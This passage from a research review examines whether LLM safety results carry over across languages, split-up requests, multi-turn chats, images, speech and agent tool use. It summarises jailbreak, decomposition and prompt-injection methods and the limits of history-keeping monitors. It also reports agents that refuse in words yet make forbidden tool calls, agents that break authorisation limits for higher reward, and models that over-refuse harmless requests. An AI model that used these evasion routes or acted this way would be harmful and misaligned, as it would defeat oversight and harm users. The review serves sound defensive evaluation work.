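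The same thing happens with newer models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, attacks on Aya 101, an open multilingual model, succeeded 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English. The paper attributes this to poor comprehension, because the model scored only 0.28 on a measure of how well it understood Yoruba.

Poor translation can hide failures too. When Marx and Dunaiski had native speakers correct the machine translations and hold long conversations with the models, the attack success rate rose from 49% to 62% in Zulu and from 46% to 58% in Xhosa. They conclude that translation quality decides whether such attacks work, but much of the gain in Zulu may have come from people adapting to what the model said. The rate in English, which needed no translation, also rose from 73% to 88% when people took over from the script.

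Graders are also less reliable in low-resource languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a second automated grader checked a sample of the first grader's verdicts on harmful requests. Agreement between the two (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.53 in English to 0.31 in low-resource languages. The very high rates for Bashkir and Tajik deserve similar caution, because the classifier that graded them, WildGuard, was trained on English.

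*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures how likely a model is to produce a standard refusal phrase, without using graders, and finds the probability close to zero. But a model that declines in other words or writes nonsense would get the same result as one that complies. An increase in refusals can also mislead. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study of 12 Indian languages in which prompts in a rigid data format produced more refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

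### Training on 43 languages and on three phrases

The best evidence that refusal can carry over to new languages comes from an experiment Neuwinger and colleagues published in October 2026. They replaced the harmful words in harmful English requests with labelled blanks, translated these templates and filled the blanks back in. They also filled the same templates with harmless words, so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing a certain kind of sentence. They trained three small open models on this material in English and 43 other languages, then tested them on different requests in those languages and in 16 that the safety training had left out.

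| Model | Attack success, 43 trained languages | Attack success, 16 held-out languages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

Success rates fell almost as far in the held-out languages as in the trained ones. Apertus's rate fell from 13.7% to 1.7% even in Basque, which has no known relatives. Similarity to trained languages therefore can't fully explain the drop, although many held-out languages do have close relatives in the training set, as Bosnian does in Croatian and Serbian.

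Some languages were exceptions to these averages. Apertus improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Without those two languages, its average for the held-out group would be 1.4%, close to its average for the trained languages. Olmo got worse even in Amharic, a trained language, where its rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and in Swahili it went from refusing 0.3% of them to 45%, so part of its apparent safety is indiscriminate refusal. Native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true figures for wrongful refusal may be lower. All three models also got worse at school mathematics.

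Kim, Park and Choi (2026) got a very different result in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, which studied requests that stop partway through a sentence. Such requests make a model more likely to complete the sentence before it refuses. They defined nine categories of phrase that can end such a request. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, human graders found that 25% of complete questions and 47% of unfinished ones got harmful answers.

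Kim and colleagues then trained the model to refuse 1,000 unfinished requests with three kinds of ending. It improved markedly on only one of these kinds. Among kinds it had not seen, it improved on one and got slightly worse on most of the others. It also improved more on complete questions than on unfinished ones, even though the new training data contained no complete questions. Kim and colleagues think the model learned to react to a few distinctive phrases instead of recognising a harmful request before it was finished.

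This weakness depends on formatting. In the format that chat services put around a user's message, attacks on Llama succeeded 17% of the time with complete questions and 18% with unfinished ones, so the difference almost disappeared. The difference remained large for Qwen3-4B, another small open model (42% and 66%).

Breadth of training data is the most obvious difference between the two experiments. Neuwinger and colleagues used 44 languages and, for Apertus, about 200,000 harmful examples, while Kim and colleagues used three endings and 1,000 examples. A narrower comparison also suggests that breadth helps. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B failed on 23% of MultiJail when its training was restricted to high-resource languages, a higher failure rate than with the paper's main method. But the October and July experiments also differ in their training methods, their use of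 harmless examples and the kind of variation they studied, so comparing them can't show how much breadth alone contributes.

Testing in many languages doesn't ensure coverage of different wordings either. Neuwinger and colleagues paraphrased their templates and filled each one in several ways. When the original request already had a manipulative framing, the paraphrases broke all seven open models in that comparison more often than the main templates did, by up to 3.7 percentage points. Paraphrasing plain requests made no such difference. Testing only one filled-in version of each template would have missed about half of the templates that worked in at least one version.

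### Do a language change and another attack add up?

An attacker can change the language and use another jailbreak at the same time. If the two effects add up, a developer who has tested each attack separately will underestimate how effective the combination is.

In a 2023 test of GPT-4 by Deng and colleagues, an English jailbreak text worked more often, on average, when the request after it was in another language. It got unsafe answers to 28% of English requests and an average of 41% of requests in the nine other languages.

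Addagada found the opposite in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (September 2026). He tested a structural attack, which disguises a harmful request as a data-completion exercise, on two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite. He used 30 requests covering general harms and another 30 covering financial crime. In English, plain requests succeeded at most 7% of the time, while the structural attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Combining the attack with Spanish, Hindi or Arabic lowered its success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons. The largest drop was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on financial crime, from 100% in English to 33% in Arabic.

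The two results are less contradictory than they look. Deng and colleagues translated the request itself, whereas Addagada left the prompt in English and told the model to answer in another language. He therefore didn't test whether the models would recognise a harmful request written in Arabic. His attack also succeeded so often in English that changing the language of the answer could barely raise the success rate. His grader required specific, usable instructions, so a vague answer in Hindi counted as a failed attack.

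The largest drop needs a different explanation. In the financial tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash replied in English 78% to 89% of the time when told to use Spanish or Arabic. Addagada suggests that the language instruction acted as an extra trigger for refusal. In a repeat of the experiment, a second grader from another company agreed with the first on 93% of verdicts, so the drop is unlikely to be a grading error.

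The evidence for a general rule is limited. With 30 requests in each cell, only four of the 12 differences were statistically significant on their own. Addagada's overall test treats the 12 comparisons as independent, but each group of three shares the same English baseline, so the test overstates the certainty. None of the languages was rare, and both models came from one company. Testers should measure combinations directly, because the separate results don't predict even the direction of the combined effect.

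### What a pass in English supports

For a widely used language such as French or Korean, a pass in English is useful evidence only if the same model has behaved similarly in both languages before. Qwen3.5-27B has such a record. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, it failed on 0.5% of harmful requests in English and an average of 0.4% across translations into 59 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B failed on none of the 200 English requests but on 13.7% of the translated ones. The smaller Olmo-3-7B failed on 1.3% in English, 8.5% in French and 38.6% in Korean, so failure rates can differ widely even between major languages. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English, failing on 13% of requests compared with 5.3% in translation. Translators and competent graders are easy to find for widely used languages, so a developer has little reason to infer results from English instead of testing directly.

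A pass in English is very weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request in a rare language. Testing that language directly requires native speakers to check the translations and grading, and harmless questions to confirm that the model understands the language. If it doesn't, a low attack success rate reflects the model's current poor grasp of the language. The developer should expect the rate to change when the next version understands the language better, as happened with encoded text between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

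Text that mixes languages needs its own test even if the model has passed in each language separately. In the experiment with five wordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on different requests depending on the wording. Marx and Dunaiski cite an older attack that translated individual words of a request into different languages at random and got harmful answers from GPT-4 40% of the time. But GPT-4 refused 99% of plain English requests and 96% of Chinese ones when Yong and colleagues tested it.

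## Does refusing a whole request cover the same request split into parts?

An attacker who rewords or translates a harmful request is still asking for the harmful content, so a grader can recognise a failure by reading the answer. In a decomposition attack, the attacker asks only for information the model could properly give anyone, then combines the answers elsewhere. A model trained to refuse every harmful request in every language could still have no defence against this, because there may be no single reply it should have withheld.

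### Three questions about the colonel

Suppose that five characters in a novel could have shot the colonel: his nephew, his widow, the doctor, the cook and the gardener. The publisher's chatbot refuses to name the killer. A reader then asks it three questions, each in a new conversation: who was in the library at nine o'clock (the nephew, the widow and the doctor), who had a key to the gun cupboard (the widow, the doctor and the gardener), and whose alibi was false (the widow's and the cook's). Only the widow is on all three lists, so the reader can work out that she is the killer.

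A tester who graded these conversations separately would be right to pass every one, because each answer leaves two or three suspects and any reader halfway through the book might want it. The measured attack success rate would be zero, even though the reader who combined the answers knows the ending.

The test showed that no individual reply was harmful, but the publisher wants to claim that readers can't get the endings from the chatbot. Grading more replies wouldn't establish that claim, because it also requires that harmless replies never add up to a harmful result, and here they do.

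Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring what the attacker learns instead of whether the model refuses. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before questioning the model, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. Their measure of leaked information is

$$p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

If the reader first considers all five suspects equally likely, the measure (in natural logarithms) rises with each question while the grader's verdict stays the same.

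| Question just answered | Suspects left | Probability of the widow | Leaked information | Verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.20 | 0 | – |
| Who was in the library? | 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Pass |
| Who had a key? | 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Pass |
| Whose alibi was false? | 1 | 1.00 | 1.61 | Pass |

Glukhov and colleagues applied the measure to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. A small open model attacked a larger model by asking it questions, and a filter checked both the questions and the answers. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a single prompt. Splitting also triggered the filter less often (0.34 times per attack, compared with 1.15). The difference in chemistry (0.48 compared with 0.32) could be due to chance, although it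 was significant with another attacking model. Answering a multiple-choice question correctly is far from being able to make anything, so these results show that information leaks but not how dangerous the leak is.

The same paper proves that any defence that caps this kind of leak must also make the model less useful to honest users. For example, the publisher could stop the chatbot from discussing alibis at all, but the chatbot would then be less useful to people reading a detective novel.

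### Who can see the whole request?

Whether any safeguard could detect the reader's plan depends on where she asks her questions.

| Where the attacker puts the parts | Safeguard that could see the whole |
|---|---|
| In several turns of one conversation | The model itself, or a classifier that reads the whole conversation |
| In separate sessions on one account | A monitor that keeps the account's history |
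| In several accounts | A monitor that compares accounts, helped by identity checks |
| In models from several companies | None that a single developer runs |

Attackers already split harmful requests into parts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which hackers used Anthropic's coding product against about thirty targets. The hackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

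### Several turns in one conversation

A split request is easiest to defend against within a single conversation, because the model can read every part. Even there, results from single messages carry over badly. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each. They got past one defence on 70.4% of requests, although it had stopped every automated attack in its developers' own tests. Against the other three, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, but the experiment can't show how much the extra turns contributed, because it also replaced automated attackers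 with people.

In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Cisco researchers Conley and Chang report automated tests of both kinds on 15 commercial models. The table gives attack success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

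Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models in conversation but one of the higher rates on single messages, so neither test is reliably harder. Conley and Chang used separate sets of attacks for the two tests, so part of the gap between each model's two rates may come from the choice of attacks. They also tested the models without the filters and system prompts of finished products.

Most of these conversations used persuasion, such as role-play or gradual escalation, and ended in a reply that a grader could mark as harmful. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) comes closer to testing decomposition. It took four open models that had failed on none of the single-message attacks and split the requests over four turns, with a monitor watching the sequence. The attack success rate ranged from 5.0% for OLMo-3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-r1, although the single-message attacks had shown no difference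 between the models.

Higher success rates for multi-turn attacks can be misleading, though. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that a multi-turn method may succeed more often simply because it makes more attempts. An average can also hide that the increase comes almost entirely from one category of attack. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, one category succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts, while success rates in the other categories hardly changed.

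The leading models of late 2026 hold up much better in tests that include conversations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a firm that tests AI models, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, across a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts succeeded independently, 24 tries at 2.9% would give an attacker about even odds of at least one success. These rates cover jailbreaks, so they don't measure what someone could assemble from answers that the models are right to give.

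### Separate requests

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that refuse a whole question still help answer it in parts. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that weak models got wrong, guarded models refused, and strong models without safeguards could answer. A weak model then split each question into parts, sent them to a guarded model, and used the replies to answer the question. Every method could call the guarded model up to twelve times per question, so a larger number of attempts doesn't explain the differences between methods.

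GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. A multi-turn jailbreak raised this to 13.0% and the best single-turn jailbreak to 18.7%, while two methods of splitting the request reached 45.3% and 50.6%. The increase from 1.3% overstates how much the attacker was helped, because refusals counted as wrong answers and a person could get some questions right by guessing. The weak model alone, which did about as well as guessing, is a fairer baseline.

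Splitting wasn't always the best attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a jailbreak produced correct answers to 88.7% of the questions, while splitting produced at most 82.0%. Splitting had its clearest lead on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best, so resistance to jailbreaks is poor evidence of resistance to splitting. GPT-5 refused some of the parts and answered only 48.3% of them.

Newer models refused far fewer parts in tests by Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), reported in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They wrote 253 harmful office and computing tasks for models that act through software tools. They then had another model split each task into about six parts and started a new conversation for each part. Six of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, these six models refused at least one part in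 only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7% to 68.3% of the split ones. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes.

Three classifiers given the parts one at a time labelled about 97% of them harmless, and human review of 150 parts nearly always confirmed the labels. The models' answers were therefore mostly correct under a single-response test. But Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to split cleanly, so the completion rates don't apply to harmful tasks in general.

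A partial refusal may not help much either. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 600 harmful goals into five questions each. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and 19.2% in part. The researchers warn that partial answers can still help someone who combines the replies.

They also argue that the risk can grow as models get better at answering harmless questions. Imagine an ideal model that reproduces the pattern of answers in its training data exactly, and let R* be the chance that its answers to k harmless questions combine into something forbidden. They prove that the same chance R for a real model satisfies

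$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta/2}$$

where Δ measures how far the real model's answers depart from the ideal ones on average. Better models have a smaller Δ, so if the training data already contain the scattered ingredients of something harmful, R can't stay far below R*. The bound is too loose to put a number on any real system. For five questions it is empty once Δ reaches 0.4 nats (a unit of information) per answer, and a departure of 0.002 nats per token is enough for that in a 200-token answer. An experiment agrees with the direction of the argument. In two families of open models, a panel of AI judges more often preferred the larger models' recombined answers as help towards the harmful goal. A developer who has tested split requests on one model should therefore test them again on its more capable successor.

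### A strong model and a weak one

An attacker can send the parts to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave an attacker a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly doesn't. The strong model does the difficult, harmless part and the weak one does the easy, harmful part. One experiment had 300 tasks that each involved writing a working program with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus completed none alone. Llama 2 70B completed 2.0% alone, and 3.3% when it split the tasks and did every part itself. Together the two models completed 42.7%.

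Llama 2 scored low when it did every part itself, so splitting alone wasn't enough and the attacker needed the strong model's ability. With Mistral 7B as the weak model, the rate rose from 24.3% to 49.7%, a smaller gain because Mistral could already do about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-4 did the grading. All of these models are now old, but the problem remains, because Claude's developer could have inspected every reply without finding a harmful one. Jones and colleagues note that another company's release can also change the result after the developer has finished testing.

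### Monitors that keep a history

If single messages reveal too little, a developer can judge a user's whole record. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3, a standard classifier, on one part at a time. It scored a harmful part above a harmless one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then kept each user's 30 most suspicious messages and had a language model read them together. Llama-3-70B scored a harmful message above a harmless one 71% of the time when it read messages separately, and a harmful user above a harmless one 86% of the time when it read each user's messages together. An attacker could still cause many false alarms by mixing in harmless requests, and the method assumes that the attacker uses only one account.

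The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups similar conversations from different accounts as they arrive and passes suspicious groups to a language model. In simulated traffic, it caught split hacking tasks about 30% earlier than a monitor that read one conversation at a time, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. This advantage in detection time shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic.

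Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that such monitors have a limit. Suppose three accounts each ask the publisher's chatbot one of the questions about the colonel. The accounts may belong to three curious readers, or to one reader who is collecting the answers. The publisher's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on them will give the same result. A better classifier doesn't help, because the records don't show who receives the answers.

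The publisher can then stop the collector only by blocking some innocent readers too. For an attacker with one attempt, when the records give no clue to who will combine the answers, the lowest success rate that any defence can reach is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

where B is the expected number of innocent requests that the defender blocks and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Halving the attacker's success costs half of D, and letting the attacker retry makes protection harder still. The cost falls sharply if innocent users keep recognisable accounts, because a brand-new account is then a clue. In one comparison with a single attempt, complete protection meant blocking 0.8% of innocent requests when those users had stable accounts and 17.5% when everyone's accounts were new.

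Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies (one of them no defence at all) on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. No policy stopped the attacks while staying within these limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, the policies that kept to the limits let at least 99% of split tasks through at the first attempt.

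One of the ten was an adaptation of the cross-account monitor that had done well in Brown and colleagues' tests. The two papers used very different innocent traffic, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, while Sun and colleagues used innocent requests for exactly what the attacker needed. Nobody has published data on how often real users make such requests, so we can't predict from either result how well a monitor would work on a live service. A developer who relies on a monitor needs evidence about the service's users as well as the monitor's classifier, including how easily a banned person can open another account.

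### Would splitting help a novice?

A developer may reply that splitting a dangerous task takes skill and time. To ask about the key to the gun cupboard, the reader must realise that the key matters, then fit the answers together and notice if one is wrong. People who can do all this for a weapon may need little help from a chatbot, and the rest may never get started. Jones and colleagues partly agree, since an attacker who can already produce the harmful output gains nothing by combining models.

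Some evidence supports the reply. Li and colleagues' red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity and struggled to extract biosecurity knowledge within 30 minutes. The researchers removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work on 43 questions, but the success rate was still lower than for general harmful requests. However, the model had also undergone training to remove the knowledge, so the red-teamers' inexperience may not have been the main obstacle.

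A program can do the splitting, which is evidence against this reply. In the 2025 biology tests, a small model split questions it couldn't answer itself, and Brown and colleagues improved it by training it on 700 harmless examples. In their 2026 work, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone but 36.7% to 40.0% when it directed copies of GPT-5.2 that each saw only a fragment. But researchers built and tuned these programs, and the program received automatic confirmation when it solved a hacking exercise. Laboratory work offers no such check, so the reply is more plausible for biological weapons than for hacking.

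A randomised trial could measure how much splitting helps. Researchers would need a harmless task that takes expertise, and a strong model with safeguards trained to refuse that task as if it were dangerous. They would recruit people without the expertise, give all of them internet access and a weak model without safeguards, and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would get nothing more, one would also get the guarded model, one would get the guarded model and a program that splits tasks, and one would get the strong model with its safeguards removed. The researchers would record how many people in each group finished, how long they took and how many errors they missed.

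If the guarded model added almost nothing even with the splitting program, the reply would be right for people and tasks like those in the trial. If only the people with the program did well, the obstacle would be the skill needed to split requests, which would protect the public only until such programs were easy to get. If people with the guarded model did nearly as well as those with the unguarded one, refusing the whole request would have prevented very little. Risk models based on attackers' effort could also use the recorded times.

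## Does a result for text hold for images, speech and tool use?

Nearly all the attacks described so far are typed text, and nearly all the failures are written answers. Many systems now also accept photos, recordings and files. Some are agents, meaning the model can act through tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. A developer who has tested a system only with text needs a further reason to think the result holds for other inputs and for tool use.

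### The path of a request

Suppose the publisher's chatbot has three safeguards: a filter that checks typed messages, refusal training on typed questions about endings, and a second filter that checks the written reply. A reader who types "Who killed the colonel?" has to get past all three. If she uploads a photo of the question and types "Please answer this", the first filter receives only those three words. An image encoder turns the photo into numbers the model can process, and the refusal training may have included nothing like them.

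Some systems transcribe speech before passing it to the model, so the filter can check the words. Others feed the sound directly to the model, so there is no text to check, and the model also receives the speaker's tone and any background noise.

An agent can also receive a request through something it reads. For example, a user may ask it to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to do something else. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and the user is often the victim. By the time the agent opens the page, the filter has already passed the user's harmless message.

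| How the request arrives | What the filter on typed messages receives | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | The request | Text of the kind used in refusal training |
| Photo of text | Only the message sent with the photo | Encoded pixels |
| Speech, transcribed first | The transcript, if the system sends it through the filter | Text, with any transcription errors |
| Speech, fed in directly | Nothing | Encoded sound |
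| Web page, file or tool result | Only the user's original task | Text that the user didn't write |

The filter on replies is the most likely to work in every row, because the killer's name is the same text however the reader asked for it. But an agent can do harm without writing anything harmful in its reply. If the chatbot can send email, it could attach the last chapter to a message and reply "Done", and the filter on replies would have nothing to block.

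A test with text gives no evidence of how well filters for images, audio and video work. *Omni-UBench* (2026) compared 15 models and filters on more than 183,000 samples of text, images, audio and video. Existing filters struggled with requests whose harmful intent was hidden across several channels, and overreacted to certain patterns in text.

### Images and speech

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) put 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, using text, images, video and speech, and sent them to 11 models. A model that can't make out a picture or a noisy recording will look safe, so they also asked each model to describe the input and counted only the requests it had understood. The table shows, for each of four models, the share of those requests that got a harmful answer.

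| Model | One channel | Text plus one other channel | Text, speech and pictures or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

The two Gemini models have almost the same rate in the first column, but the newer one gave harmful answers more than twice as often when a request combined speech, pictures and text. VITA-1.5, an open model, has the lowest rate of the four for single channels and one of the higher rates for combinations. The first column averages text with images, video and speech, so the table doesn't show how the rate changes from text alone to any one of the others.

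Gaps in training data are a likely cause. Pan and colleagues tried four safety-training datasets, two with text alone and two with images and text, and found none of any other type. They then converted the data into more channels and trained on the results. The same amount of training helped less as the combinations of channels became more complex, so converting existing examples into new formats may not be enough.

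How easily a model can read an image also affects whether an attack succeeds. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) studied harmful instructions displayed as pictures of text, which get past filters that check only typed text. The attacks succeeded less often when the numerical representations of the picture and the text were further apart, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. A low success rate for blurred or tiny text may therefore mean that the model had trouble reading it, much as a low rate in Hmong reflected GPT-4's poor understanding of the language.

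*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that spoken harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded 7.1% of the time. Changing how a request sounded could substantially change whether models complied. An input filter caught openly malicious speech but was much less effective against requests placed in a harmless-looking context and against changes in the sound.

*Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared text and speech for one class of jailbreak. On one set of requests, the success rate against GPT-4o Realtime was 44% in text and 58% in speech, and against Gemini 2.0 Flash it was 86% and 89%. Against Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, the success rate was slightly lower in speech than in text. The researchers enhanced the spoken version of the attack, so the switch from text to speech may not account for the whole difference. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026.

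### Refusing in words and acting anyway

It first became clear in 2024 that a model can refuse harmful tasks in chat but attempt them as an agent. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful tasks in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for an agent that controls a web browser. For example, the chatbot's task was to write a scam email, and the agent's was to write one to a particular address. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. When people reworded the tasks, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of them and an agent built on o1-preview attempted 63. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them on its own.

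In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared how five open models responded to the same harmful requests in chat and with tools. They wrote 384 requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in both versions. They checked every tool call using fixed rules to detect problems such as a missing approval or a demand for protected data.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
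|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last two columns are P(fail B) and P(fail B | pass A), where A is the chat version and B is the version with tools. A refusal in chat lowered the chance of an unsafe call by only 5% to 23%, depending on the model. By comparison, a pass in English roughly halved GPT-4o-mini's chance of failing in Chinese.

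The second version changed the wording as well as the channel by naming the tools to use, so the tools alone may not explain the gap. Command R's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models a great deal. On requests that the models refused in chat, the reminders cut the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen, compared with a neutral prompt.

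A model can refuse in writing and still make a forbidden tool call in the same conversation. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six commercial and open models through 17,420 simulated tasks and recorded what each model wrote and which tools it called. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. When the system prompt contained safety reminders instead, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

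Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less. With a neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of the runs with a forbidden request. Among runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These rates are based on attempted calls in a simulation where most rules counted any use of a sensitive data tool as a violation, so they don't measure how much harm would follow.

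Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply after the last tool call, so some of the refusals may have come after the harmful action. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an agent that declined to submit spam after already submitting it. A tester who graded only the final message would have recorded a pass.

Results can also differ between two kinds of text that an agent reads. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 multi-step browser tasks and planted malicious instructions in the web pages. None of the 140 attacks worked. Saban also put malicious instructions in skill files, which a coding agent loads to learn how to do a task. The most successful of these attacks worked in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4.

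Saban concludes that developers have hardened these models mainly for the browser, where attacks have had the most attention. That is plausible, but the two tests differ in how much authority the text appears to have as well as in the channel, since a coding agent has good reason to follow a skill file and none to obey a stranger's web page.

### Safety training in new settings

Even if testing in one channel is weak evidence about another, safety training might still improve behaviour in all of them. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DailySafe*, using 195 conversations that unfold over several messages and photos. The users have innocent aims but run into hazards. In one conversation, a user handles raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks about preparing tomatoes on it. A safe model has to notice that nobody has mentioned washing the board.

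Five existing safety methods, each applied to two versions of the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B, raised the share of conversations handled safely in five of the ten combinations and lowered it in the other five. The best result was 13.0%, up from 6.2%. One method lowered the rate from 6.2% to 1.2% and left the model giving useful help in only 0.3% of conversations. Much larger models did well without these methods. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each handled more than 92% of the conversations safely. The poor transfer may therefore be limited to small models.

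The experiment also compares channels more directly, by replacing the photos with written descriptions. This made 14 of the 16 tested models safer, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro improved by 31 percentage points. The people who wrote the descriptions may have picked out the details that mattered, which would make the text version easier. Even so, a developer who tested only with descriptions would have overestimated how safe most of these models are with photos. DailySafe measures whether models notice hazards, so it can't show how often they would refuse a malicious user.

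*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) found more transfer when training an agent to respect limits on what it was authorised to do. In these tasks, the agent could score higher by breaking a stated rule, for example by sending more requests to an outside service than the user had allowed. Shen trained one copy of a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, only to do the work, and another with a penalty for any violation. Under a tight limit, the original model finished without a violation 73% of the time, the copy trained only for work 25%, and the penalised copy 92%. The benefit carried over to new scenarios, to other wordings of the permission, and to limits set for each account instead of overall.

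The penalty's effect carried over only in part when the test changed what the agent's actions do and which of them count as violations. Shen trained two agents on software repair, one only to do the work and one also penalised for violations, and tested them on allocating resources. The agent trained only for work broke a rule and profited from it in 45% of attempts, and the penalised one did so in 27%. Shen also tested agents trained on resource tasks, which had to publish work under evidence rules that changed partway through. The penalised agent finished 89% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53% for the agent trained only for work. When an approval itself created new obligations, the figures were 63% and 27%.

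The comparisons across mechanisms probably make the penalty look better than it is, because training only for work can make an agent much worse than the original model, as the drop from 73% to 25% shows. All of Shen's tasks also used text and tools, so we would need further evidence to claim that the transfer he found extends to images or speech.

### Image attacks that fail on other models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. They adjusted an image's pixels step by step until it made one model answer harmful requests, then showed the image to other models. The image always worked on the original model and almost never on any other. Adjusting an image against eight models at once didn't help it work on a new model, unless the eight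 were nearly identical to the new one.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose a network computes

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

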